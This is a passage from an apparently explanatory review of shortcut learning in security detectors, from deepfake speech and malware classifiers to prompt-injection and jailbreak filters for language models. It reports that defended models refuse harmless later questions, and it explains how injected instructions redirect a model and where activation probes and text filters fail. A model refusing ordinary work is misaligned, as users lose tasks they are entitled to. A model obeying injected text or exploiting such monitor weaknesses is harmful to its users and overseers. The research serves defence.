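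A detector that relies on an artefact may still be able to learn a better signal from the same data. Arp and colleagues also tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using 1,632 files from a programming contest. Contestants often paste the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never use. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6–7% below its original level. The programs could have relied on coding style from the start, but the templates were easier to use.

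Fake speech is the clearest example of a mark left by the tool that made a sample. ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used collection of genuine and computer-generated speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that its genuine recordings began and ended with much longer silences than many of the fakes. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silences from their training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished systems start speaking at once.

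Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence. It reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, and guessing gives 50%. On another part of the collection, its equal error rate was 31.1%, because fewer of the synthesisers there could be detected by their silences.

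The researchers then tested full speech detectors. RawNet2, a standard detector, had an equal error rate of 3.6% when trained on the original recordings and 15.5% when trained on recordings with the silences trimmed. Another network, trained with the silences intact, had an equal error rate of 7.4% on ordinary test recordings and 35.3% on trimmed ones. Adding the length of the silence as an input did not improve the detectors' scores, presumably because they could already measure it from the sound.

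Trimming silences also removes the faint noise of the room and the microphone, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate. Müller and colleagues regard that noise as legitimate evidence and object only to the uneven lengths of the silences. Some synthesisers fill their pauses with exact zeros. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) treats this as a shortcut too, and trims the pauses so that the detector can't learn it. This stricter approach makes sense for a detector that has to withstand attackers, since they could easily add recorded room noise to a fake.

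Removing the silences does not by itself produce a good detector. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), detectors retrained on speech without silence did much better on the development recordings but still did poorly on fakes from unfamiliar synthesisers. The silences had apparently made those fakes easier to detect. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) reports that the top-ranked systems in the 2021 ASVspoof competition did worse on hidden test recordings with the non-speech parts cut out. The drop was larger for speech generated from text than for real voices converted to sound like someone else.

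The problem partly returned in a later collection, ASVspoof 5. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) found that most of the collection's training recordings begin without a delay, and that the rest are either genuine or produced by two particular attack methods. A detector could therefore still learn something from the delay, although the paper found no such pattern in the development recordings.

Sometimes the irrelevant mark is as simple as file size. Cardeira tested methods that turn program files into pictures and train a neural network to sort them. On 10,010 unpacked files from 12 malware families and two benign groups, all four types of picture gave perfect accuracy, but so did a simple classifier that received only the file size. The task was mainly to tell malware families apart, but the benign groups were just as easy to recognise by size. A perfect score on this collection is therefore no evidence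 that a network has learned anything about malware.

### Synthetic and laboratory examples

Some attacks are so rare that researchers have to create malicious examples themselves. Google has few examples of insider threats, in which employees misuse their access to company data or outsiders take over their accounts. Its detector, described in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), has been in use since 2018 and trains without any examples of attacks.

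Facade represents each event as an action paired with a context. The action describes a document or other resource by listing who has opened it before, and the context describes the employee by job, length of service and colleagues. Real pairs from the company's logs serve as benign examples. The system makes stand-ins for attacks by combining one person's action with another person's context. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip design, the made-up pairs are Alice's context with the chip design and Bob's context with the budget.

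Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a model trained to separate real pairs from made-up ones will rank them by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action, context) / (P(action) × P(context))

The lift is how often an action and a context occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. Suppose accountants make 2% of all accesses at a company but 60% of accesses to the payroll file. An accountant opening that file has a lift of 0.6/0.02, or 30. If engineers make half of all accesses but only 1% of those to the payroll file, an engineer opening it has a lift of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and should receive a high anomaly score.

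This works only if the two halves describe the right things. Kantchelian and colleagues construct a case where each half contains only the employee's username. The names match in every real pair and differ in every made-up one, so a model that compares them separates the two classes almost perfectly. It can do this without any training. If the model assigns each username a random list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists, the distance is zero for every real pair.

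Such a model would be useless for security. When a dishonest engineer opens the payroll file, the event is real, so the two usernames match and the model scores it as perfectly normal. The proof about lift still holds, because mismatched usernames never occur in the real logs and so have a lift of zero. But the proof guarantees the best ranking only for the features supplied, and usernames alone contain no information about whether the access was appropriate.

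Less obvious details could have the same effect. If the action records when it happened and the context records when the system last updated that context, a model may learn to match the times. Web requests contain login cookies and descriptions of the user's browser, which can identify a person almost as well as a name. The more detail designers include, the more likely they are to introduce such a shortcut.

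The username model is a hypothetical warning, and the real system, Facade, did better. Kantchelian and colleagues asked 15 employees to play attackers and look for sensitive information outside their normal work. If analysts could investigate ten people a day from a workforce of more than 100,000, Facade's rankings would have led them to three or four of the 15. Facade had evidently learned something about unusual access from the made-up pairs, and the researchers could show this because they tested it on attacks that people had carried out.

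Malware researchers have plenty of real malicious programs, but they usually record how these programs behave in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. An antivirus product has to judge programs by what they do on customers' computers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two settings in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They collected behaviour records from two commercial sandboxes and obtained about a million records from real Windows machines, covering 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The table gives the recall of their best type of detector at a false-positive rate of 1%.

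| Training records | Test records | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox A | Sandbox A | 93.2% |
| Sandbox A | Sandbox B | 63.5% |
| Sandbox A | Real machines | 16.7% |
| Real machines | Real machines | 49.5% |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the versions of the detector that did best on the real-machine test. When they chose by performance on sandbox A, as a developer without real-machine data might have to, recall on real machines was 11.2%.

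Part of the gap comes from marks that are linked to malice in only one sandbox. In sandbox A, a file name beginning "SogouExp" appeared in the records of 9% of programs, all of them malicious. On real machines, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Similarly, every program in sandbox B with a certain file name containing "Python" in its record was malicious, but that name was useless for detecting malware elsewhere. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 such marks and attribute them to how each sandbox was set up, including which applications were installed.

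Another such mark is a short record of a program's behaviour. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 40–80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes, often by stopping early when it detects one. Because stopping early leaves a very short record, detectors trained in a sandbox learned to treat the shortest records as signs of malice. This improved their sandbox scores, but on a customer's computer, with no sandbox to detect, the same program keeps running and a short record no longer indicates malware.

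Part of the fall in recall from 93.2% to 16.7% came from harder test cases rather than shortcuts. The real-machine records covered only programs that earlier stages of an antivirus product had failed to classify. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the real-machine test, recall dropped to 63.2% even though the environment had not changed. On this estimate, the harder mix accounts for about 30 of the 76.5 percentage points lost.

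Ordinary gaps in what a sandbox records account for some of the other 46 points. For example, the launcher for the game platform Roblox starts a game when someone clicks on it. Neither sandbox recorded this, so a detector trained there had no example of it. Such missing information lowers recall on real machines, as do the misleading file names and short records. Training on real-machine records helped with both problems. A detector trained on those records, with only about 500 malicious programs, had nearly three times the recall on real machines of one trained on 46,400 from sandbox A.

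## Why training settles on the easier signal

A dataset that contains a shortcut usually contains core features too, and some of them may predict the label better. Gradient descent, the usual optimiser for neural networks, can still favour the shortcut. How far it moves a feature's weight at each step depends on how large the feature is and how simply it relates to the label, as well as on how often it predicts the label correctly.

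### The first step

Suppose a detector receives two features. The core feature is +1 or −1 and its sign matches the label in 95% of training examples. The shortcut is +10 or −10 and its sign matches the label in 90%. The two features make their errors independently. With labels written as +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, the detector calculates

raw score = w₁ × core + w₂ × shortcut

and classifies an example as malicious if the result is positive. The cross-entropy loss for one example is ln(1 + e^(−label × raw score)), which is also called the logistic loss.

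To lower this loss, gradient descent raises each weight by a chosen step size times the average, over all examples, of

(probability given to the wrong label) × label × feature

Both weights start at zero, so the detector gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 on every example. For the core feature, label × feature is +1 in 95% of examples and −1 in 5%, so it averages 0.9, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.45. For the shortcut, the average is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 4.

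With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.0225 for the core feature and 0.2 for the shortcut. The core feature now adds or subtracts 0.0225 from the raw score and the shortcut adds or subtracts 2, a ratio of about 1 to 89. The detector follows the shortcut on every example, although the core feature is right more often. The ratio is so lopsided because scale counts twice, first by making the gradient larger and then by multiplying the weight that results. A feature's first contribution is therefore proportional to

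scale² × (2 × predictivity − 1)

With these predictivities, the shortcut would only have to be 7% larger than the core feature to lead after the first step.

Engineers normally rescale features so that none is ten times as large as another, but this only removes differences in size. A signal that appears in 100 features of scale 1 has the same effect on the first training step as a single feature of scale 10, because 100 weights grow at once. Packing, for example, changes bytes throughout a file, so it can show up in many features.

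Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of the same form for a simplified neural network. The network learns the shortcut first if

shortcut strength × (2 × majority share − 1) > core strength

The core side has no predictivity factor because their core feature always matches the label. Under this condition, they prove that the expected loss early in training falls below its starting value of ln 2 (about 0.69) on majority examples and rises above it on minority examples. In the two-feature detector, one step takes the loss to about 0.13 on majority examples and 2.13 on minority examples. The average drops from 0.69 to 0.33, so a developer watching the average would see progress.

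Fazla and Hashemi observed the same order of learning on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They recorded a network's responses to the bird alone and to the background alone during training. The response to the background settled much sooner.

### Gradient starvation

The first step also weakens the signal for learning the core feature. On the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right, the detector now gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.12 instead of 0.5. Each of these examples therefore has less than a quarter of its earlier influence on every weight, including the core feature's. The gradient for the core feature's weight falls from 0.45 to 0.17, even though the core feature still contributes almost nothing to the score.

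Minority examples, which the detector now gets wrong, supply 46% of the remaining core gradient, up from 10% at the start. If the collection had fewer of them, the detector would have less left to learn from.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It showed that when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's final response to the second. The paper proved that, with cross-entropy loss, a stronger feature starves a weaker one whenever the two are coupled, meaning roughly that the same examples contain both. The proof covers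 two features and an extremely wide network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights.

Researchers illustrated this preference for the easier signal with points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard ways of preventing overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

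Their experiments on pictures are harder to interpret. A network trained to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training pictures. Starvation would produce this result, but the shortage of blond men alone might too. In another test, the researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80–90% of training examples, and made a quarter of the labels wrong, so that shape could match in at most 75%. A learner that only maximised accuracy would also have relied on colour, so this test doesn't show a preference for the less predictive feature.

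Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also help, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable on new data. They illustrate the harmful case with a book of chess games in which red arrows mark the best moves. The book contains everything a network needs to learn chess, but once the network can predict every move by following the arrows, no error remains to drive further learning.

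### When the preference washes out

If training continues, the two-feature detector comes to rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. Its data are not separable (no choice of weights classifies every example correctly), so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. Because the features' errors are independent, each feature's contribution at that minimum is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for the core feature and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the shortcut. The core feature therefore decides the classification whenever the two disagree, and accuracy rises from 90% to 95%.

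With the same step size, the shortcut is ahead after one step, and the core feature takes more than 300 further steps to overtake it. A developer who stops training early, as many do to prevent overfitting, may keep a detector that still relies mainly on the shortcut.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) reached a similar conclusion for linear regression, which predicts a number by minimising squared error. They measured reliance on a shortcut by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as a boat with a truck against the same blue background, and calculating how much the model's output still varied with the original label. On average, a model trained to its optimum with no penalty on its weights did not rely on the shortcut.

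Reliance on the shortcut appeared when training included a ridge penalty, a common safeguard against overfitting that penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty favours the shortcut because it can affect the score as much as the core feature with a smaller weight. In the two-feature detector, the core feature needs a weight of 1 to contribute 1 to the score, which adds 1 to the sum, while the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01.

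Developers usually choose the size of this penalty by looking for the lowest loss on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data and a simple enough core feature, the best value lies in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and would rely on it more if the penalty were larger. Ordinary tuning therefore favours some use of the shortcut, because it improves predictions on data from the same source.

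### When it stays

If the data are separable, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, because once a detector classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further. For a linear detector, gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

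Suppose a shortcut and the core feature both match the label in every training example, but the shortcut's values are ten times as large. The maximum-margin solution keeps the sum of squared weights small by getting most of the score from the shortcut, which needs a smaller weight to produce the same score. The shortcut contributes 100/101 of the score and the core feature 1/101. More training will not change this ratio, and the detector will follow the shortcut on any new example where the two features disagree.

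A detector can still learn the shortcut when a minority of training examples contradict it. If the detector's only inputs were the shortcut and a core feature that was always right, even one such example would lead it to end up using the core feature alone. Real detectors have many more inputs, which they can use to memorise exceptions. Suppose each file also contains a unique detail, which has the value 10 in that file and zero in all others. The detector can then rely on the shortcut for most files and use the unique details to correct its mistakes on the minority.

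With 1,000 majority files, the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut more weight than the core feature as long as there are no more than 24 minority files. The detector makes no errors in training but misclassifies every new minority file, because the details it memorised do not occur again.

This arithmetic is for linear detectors. Neural networks build their own internal features, and as Pezeshki and colleagues note, a network can have a large margin in those features but a small one in its inputs. Bombari and Mondelli studied an intermediate case, a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained final layer. When it has far more hidden units than training examples, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if the developer sets the penalty to zero. This built-in penalty is larger when the hidden units are more nonlinear. They also trained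 both layers of a network on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks. Unlike plain linear regression, these networks still relied substantially on colour and background when there was almost no penalty.

### Predictivity against availability

Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature's strength as a combination of how often the feature predicts the correct label and how easily a network can use it. Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could set these two properties independently.

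The researchers built each example from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number came from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. A feature's predictivity was the share of examples in which its number's sign matched the class. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it along its own random direction in an input of 100 values, and added the two results. A higher factor made the feature more available without changing its predictivity. In other experiments, they made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through several layers of a random network.

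Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically correct in these datasets, because two imperfect features together can be more accurate than one. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with the best possible classifier. They tested each model on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two hidden numbers and gave it a reliance score, which was 1 if the model followed only the shortcut, −1 if it followed only the core feature and 0 if it used both equally. The shortcut bias was the network's score minus the best classifier's score. In one typical setting, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. The best classifier for that setting gives the core number about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut number, regardless of how much either is amplified.

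When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, and one network in the paper had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers. Networks with nonlinear hidden units were more biased than otherwise identical networks with linear units, which stayed fairly close to the best classifier. These networks were trained on squared error, so the bias does not depend on cross-entropy, the loss that produces gradient starvation.

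The researchers repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as one of the two features. An image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. In their next test, on the Waterbirds dataset, the type of bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds against a mismatched background fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have.

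Hermann and colleagues concluded from this that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, that reasoning is circular, because it infers availability from the networks' preference for the background, which availability is meant to explain. They avoided the circularity by changing the pictures. When they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey, networks relied more on the bird.

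They also offer a theoretical argument based on kernels. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method makes a prediction by combining the training labels according to those similarities. Very wide networks behave approximately like this. The researchers asked how much such a network's predictions change when someone rescales one feature. For a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the predictions are more sensitive to the shortcut when

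a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(core) × μ(core)

Here a is a feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of its two centres from zero, which increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has 1.04, so the less predictive feature should dominate once its amplification is 24% higher. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

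Hermann and colleagues prove that the two sensitivities are always equal for a linear network. This is weaker evidence that linear models are unbiased than it may seem. In their approximation, rescaling a feature changes only the overall size of a linear network's output, which their measure ignores, so both sensitivities are zero. The same equations weight each hidden number by a² × μ, which favours the more available feature, as the maximum-margin solution does. The experiments are better evidence because their classes overlapped, so the early preference could fade during training.

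Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of neural networks to use simpler features first. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the photograph predicted the label equally well, but the trained network used only the digit.

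Du changed the pairing so that each digit narrowed the label to two possibilities and the photograph determined which was right. In training, for example, a "1" always appeared with a car or a cat. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, the network labelled 99.7% of images containing a "1" as a car or a cat. It classified 99% of the dogs in those images as cats. The network had learned something about the photographs, but used it only to choose between the two labels that the digit allowed. A detector may likewise learn a core feature but still follow a shortcut when the two conflict.

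### A relation against a single mark

A feature can also be hard to use because it is a relation between two facts. Suppose a company's monitor records whether a login came from abroad and whether the employee is travelling abroad. A login is suspicious when the two disagree. If each is true half the time, neither alone helps predict the label, and the first gradient for each in a linear detector is zero. A linear detector cannot learn this kind of rule, called exclusive or (XOR), from the two separate facts, but a network with a hidden layer can.

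*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a network learns when an XOR rule and a simpler shortcut both predict the label. Each input consists of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two values. The third is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small share of examples, and the rest are noise. All the values have the same scale, so the shortcut is more available only because it is simpler. The network has two layers with ReLU activations and trains on logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

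Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, the weights within each hidden unit line up so that the unit's response to the shortcut pushes the output in the right direction. In the second, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR rule grow by a similar percentage per step, but their initial boost is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, that factor is about 100. By the end of the second phase, the network follows the shortcut on almost every example.

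The third phase takes up most of training. Because the network already classifies majority examples correctly, their gradients shrink. The shortcut weights keep growing, but more slowly, and the network almost stops learning the XOR rule. This is gradient starvation in a nonlinear network, and the researchers could follow it from the first step.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This result holds after roughly as many training steps as the network would need to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut. The theorem does not rule out minority-group accuracy recovering later.

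The theorem also requires the minority share to be far smaller than 1/ln(d), so the share must shrink toward zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. A collection with a fixed minority share of 4%, like the packed and unpacked files in the scanner example, does not meet this condition. Only the third phase depends on this condition. The shortcut dominates early in training for any fixed minority share below one half.

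When the minority share is larger, errors on minority examples eventually push the shortcut weights back down, which lets the network learn the XOR rule. In simulations with 100 inputs, several hidden units learned the rule after about 500 steps, and with a large enough minority share the network classified both groups perfectly. Some units responded to the XOR rule, while others still responded to the shortcut.

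LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for when the rule should overtake the shortcut in an idealised network with one hidden unit. They measure time as the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. If the weight on the XOR rule starts at 0.001, the time needed is about 18 with a minority share of 10%, 84 with 1% and 571 with 0.1%. These figures ignore interactions between hidden units, and LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their evidence for this case as preliminary. On these figures, rare exceptions may delay learning of the rule for so long that a developer stops training first.

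### Bytes, words and behaviour

Byte patterns and words have the properties that training favours in these results. A network can detect a common string such as "QQSV", the compiler's mark in Mohammed and Zhang's benign files, with a single unit. To recognise that a program encrypts someone's documents without permission, it has to relate the action to the files affected and to what the user agreed to. The evidence for this in the file's raw bytes may be spread over thousands of instructions. Similarly, a network can detect the word "kill" without using the words around it, but has to relate it to those words to tell whether a request is harmful.

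Availability also depends on how designers present the data. If they run each file on an isolated machine and record unauthorised encryption as a single yes-or-no input, the classifier can use that input as easily as packing. Facade's separate action and context inputs serve a similar purpose. In both cases, the designers do part of the work that training would otherwise do, so they have to know in advance which relations matter.

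Many malware detectors consist of decision trees, to which the argument about scale does not apply. A tree splits the data by whether a feature exceeds some threshold, so multiplying the feature by ten just multiplies the threshold by ten. But standard methods build trees greedily, choosing the single split that most improves the result at each point. In the login example, splitting only on where the login came from improves nothing, and neither does splitting only on where the employee is. If an old browser version happened to correlate with malicious logins, the tree would split on that first.

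Arp and colleagues retrained author-identification programs without pasted templates, and the results fit this account. But the researchers did not track which features the programs learned first, so the experiment does not show that gradient starvation was the cause.

Research on detecting AI-generated images compares predictivity and availability more directly. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separated pictures into coarse components, such as gradual shading, and finer ones, such as texture. The researchers trained networks on several tasks that depend on texture, including telling real photographs from generated ones. The networks relied mostly on a few of the coarsest components. Removing those components from both the training and the test pictures raised accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures in every task, by up to 10%.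 The networks could therefore have done better by using the finer components. This is stronger evidence than a failure on unfamiliar data, where the preferred feature might have stopped working. But removing part of a picture may also make training easier in other ways, so availability may not account for the whole gain.

### Large pretrained models

None of these proofs covers the training of a large pretrained language model, although developers build many current detectors by training such a model further on labelled prompts. The theorem about XOR assumes small random weights, which give a simple shortcut a head start. A pretrained model instead starts with features it has already learned. It may have a feature for something close to harmful intent, in which case the core feature could be as available as any single word. It may also have features for writing style or for the format of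 a particular dataset, which would make new shortcuts available.

Evidence from image models is mixed on whether pretraining reduces reliance on the easier signal. Hermann and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large photograph collection and trained only its final layer on Waterbirds. The network still relied more on the background when the background was easier to use, though pretraining seemed to reduce the effect. Şirin and colleagues found that pretrained models could also favour coarse components of an image. Large pretrained models could do so less, but they were sometimes much less accurate than small networks trained from scratch on pictures without those components. Neither result shows how a language model will behave when a developer trains it to detect harmful prompts.

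The theory is more reliable for activation classifiers. Many of these are linear, so the arithmetic of the two-feature detector applies to them directly, with the language model's internal values as inputs. They often have thousands of inputs and fewer training examples than inputs, which almost always makes the data separable. If such a classifier trains until it fits every example, it will approach the maximum-margin solution and favour whichever internal feature varies most between the two classes. That feature could be deception or the instruction to deceive.

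## What classifiers of prompts to language models have learned

Activation classifiers are one of three kinds of system that developers use to protect language models from malicious prompts. Some of these prompts ask for something harmful, such as help with a weapon, and may be worded to get around a model's safety training (a "jailbreak"). Others are prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page, email or file so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's request.

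### Three kinds of system

A text filter is a separate, usually small classifier that reads a prompt before the language model does and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Lakera Guard are examples. An activation classifier uses the language model's internal values instead of the text. It needs little extra computation, because the language model calculates those values anyway.

The third approach is to fine-tune the language model itself to reject injected instructions. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate trusted instructions from outside data, and trains the model to follow only the trusted ones. SecAlign gives the model pairs of replies to the same attack and trains it to prefer the safe one. A fine-tuned model doesn't output a separate label, so researchers have to judge from its replies whether it has treated a prompt as an attack.

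Companies often combine these systems. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a common arrangement for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file search. A fast filter screens everything the agent reads and sends only suspicious items to a slower check, which takes about a second per item. A false alarm from the filter leads to one extra check, while a false alarm from a fine-tuned model leaves a harmless task undone. Anthropic uses activation classifiers to screen tool outputs in many of its products.

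### Harmful requests and their harmless copies

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation classifiers detect harm or only the form that harmful requests usually take. They ran Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on seven public sets of harmful prompts and four of harmless ones, and recorded the models' internal values at the end of each prompt. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate a single harmful set from a single harmless set.

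The researchers report most of their results as accuracy, which is the share of prompts that the classifier flags when every prompt in a test is harmful, and the share it does not flag when every prompt is harmless.

| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the two training sources | Either | Over 98% | – |
| Harmful prompts from unseen sets | Malicious | 0–43% | 0–43% |
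| Harmless prompts from an unseen set | Benign | 79–95% | 5–21% |
| Harmful prompts rewritten as harmless ones | Benign | 8–37% | 63–92% |
| The rewritten prompts, rephrased | Benign | 83–100% | 0–17% |
| Safe questions with alarming words | Benign | 20–60% | 40–80% |

The classifiers failed on unseen harmful prompts mostly by labelling them harmless. One classifier, using the internal values of Gemma 3 27B, caught none of the prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. These figures depend on the classifier's threshold, so they do not show whether the harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

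*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured that ranking with classifiers trained on a mix of 29 datasets. The AUC was 0.998 on new prompts from the same datasets. In a leave-one-source-out test, which trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out, it was 0.81–0.92, depending on the type of classifier. The drop is large, but these scores are still far above chance. An earlier study of 18 prompt datasets had found a similar drop. The broader training data may also have helped, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference from Wang and colleagues' results.

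Wang and colleagues next tested how well a classifier could do using words alone. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from how often each word or short phrase appears in each class. On new prompts from the training sources, these were 84–100% accurate, mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by vocabulary, and a high score on them is poor evidence that a classifier has learned anything more. But two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways, so this comparison does not show what the activation classifiers had learned.

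In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers trained on the original prompts still flagged 63–92% of these copies. The paper's caption describes the accuracy on the copies as high, but its figures show that it was low. The low accuracy supports the researchers' conclusion, because the classifiers kept flagging prompts after the harm had been removed. Still, they did not flag 8–37% of the copies, so the harmful words had made some difference.

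GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless copies without changing their meaning, and the share that the classifiers flagged fell to 17% or less. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it fell from 79% to 4% for copies of prompts in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the structure and phrasing of a request. The drop is weaker evidence that the classifiers recognised the rephrased prompts as harmless, because they also tended to let unfamiliar harmful prompts through. The researchers could have checked this by rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way and seeing whether those passed too.

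The last test used the safe questions in XSTest, which contain words that often appear in harmful requests, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process. The classifiers flagged 40–80% of these questions, so they had apparently learned to react to individual words as well as to phrasing.

Changing the classifier did not solve the problem. Logistic regression and a small neural network also did badly on the harmless copies. Classifiers trained on internal values from the first, middle or last layer of the language model all missed most of the unseen harmful prompts.

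### Position, trigger words and topic

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for similar problems in text filters and fine-tuned models. They used only harmless inputs and tried to vary one property at a time, so that any increase in rejections would be a false alarm caused by that property.

The researchers first tested position. Attackers often add injected instructions after legitimate text, so a model trained to reject injections may learn to reject whatever comes later in a prompt. The researchers put two unrelated multiple-choice questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. The table shows how often models gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

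| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Mistral results are the better evidence of a position shortcut, because both questions were in the same field of the prompt. In the Llama prompts, the second question was in a field that these defences reserve for outside data, so the models may have been reacting to the field as well as to the position. When a prompt contained five questions, the StruQ version of Mistral responded much less often to the second and later questions, while the undefended version kept responding.

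Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer from it, so a model that stopped after answering the first question would count as refusing the second. Their results therefore show that defence training made models neglect later tasks, but not that the models always classified those tasks as attacks.

To test the effect of trigger words, the researchers used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. They compared the false-positive rate on these prompts with the rate on a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts, then removed the trigger words and tested again.

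| Text filter | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's main claim about trigger words, that inserting one can raise false refusals by up to 50%, seems to come from comparing Lakera Guard's rates on two different sets of prompts, 9.1% and 58.5%. When the researchers removed the trigger words but kept the prompts otherwise the same, Lakera Guard's rate fell by only 11 percentage points, so most of the gap must have another cause. ProtectAI v2's rate fell by 30 points, which is good evidence that it relies on the words.

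The effect on fine-tuned models was smaller and less consistent. Li and colleagues asked these models to judge whether each prompt was an injection. Llama 3 with SecAlign wrongly flagged 16% of the prompts with trigger words, compared with 7% for the undefended model, but Mistral with SecAlign flagged none.

The evidence for topic bias is weaker. The researchers argue that models trained on a narrow range of attack-related text will do worse on unfamiliar subjects. For Mistral with SecAlign, for example, they report that average accuracy across three sets of science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions fell from 23.3% to 10.1%. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so fine-tuning might have made the models worse at everything. Five of the six averages they report also match those from the two-question test to within 0.1 points, so the topic result may just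 repeat the position result.

### Agents that fail before reading anything suspicious

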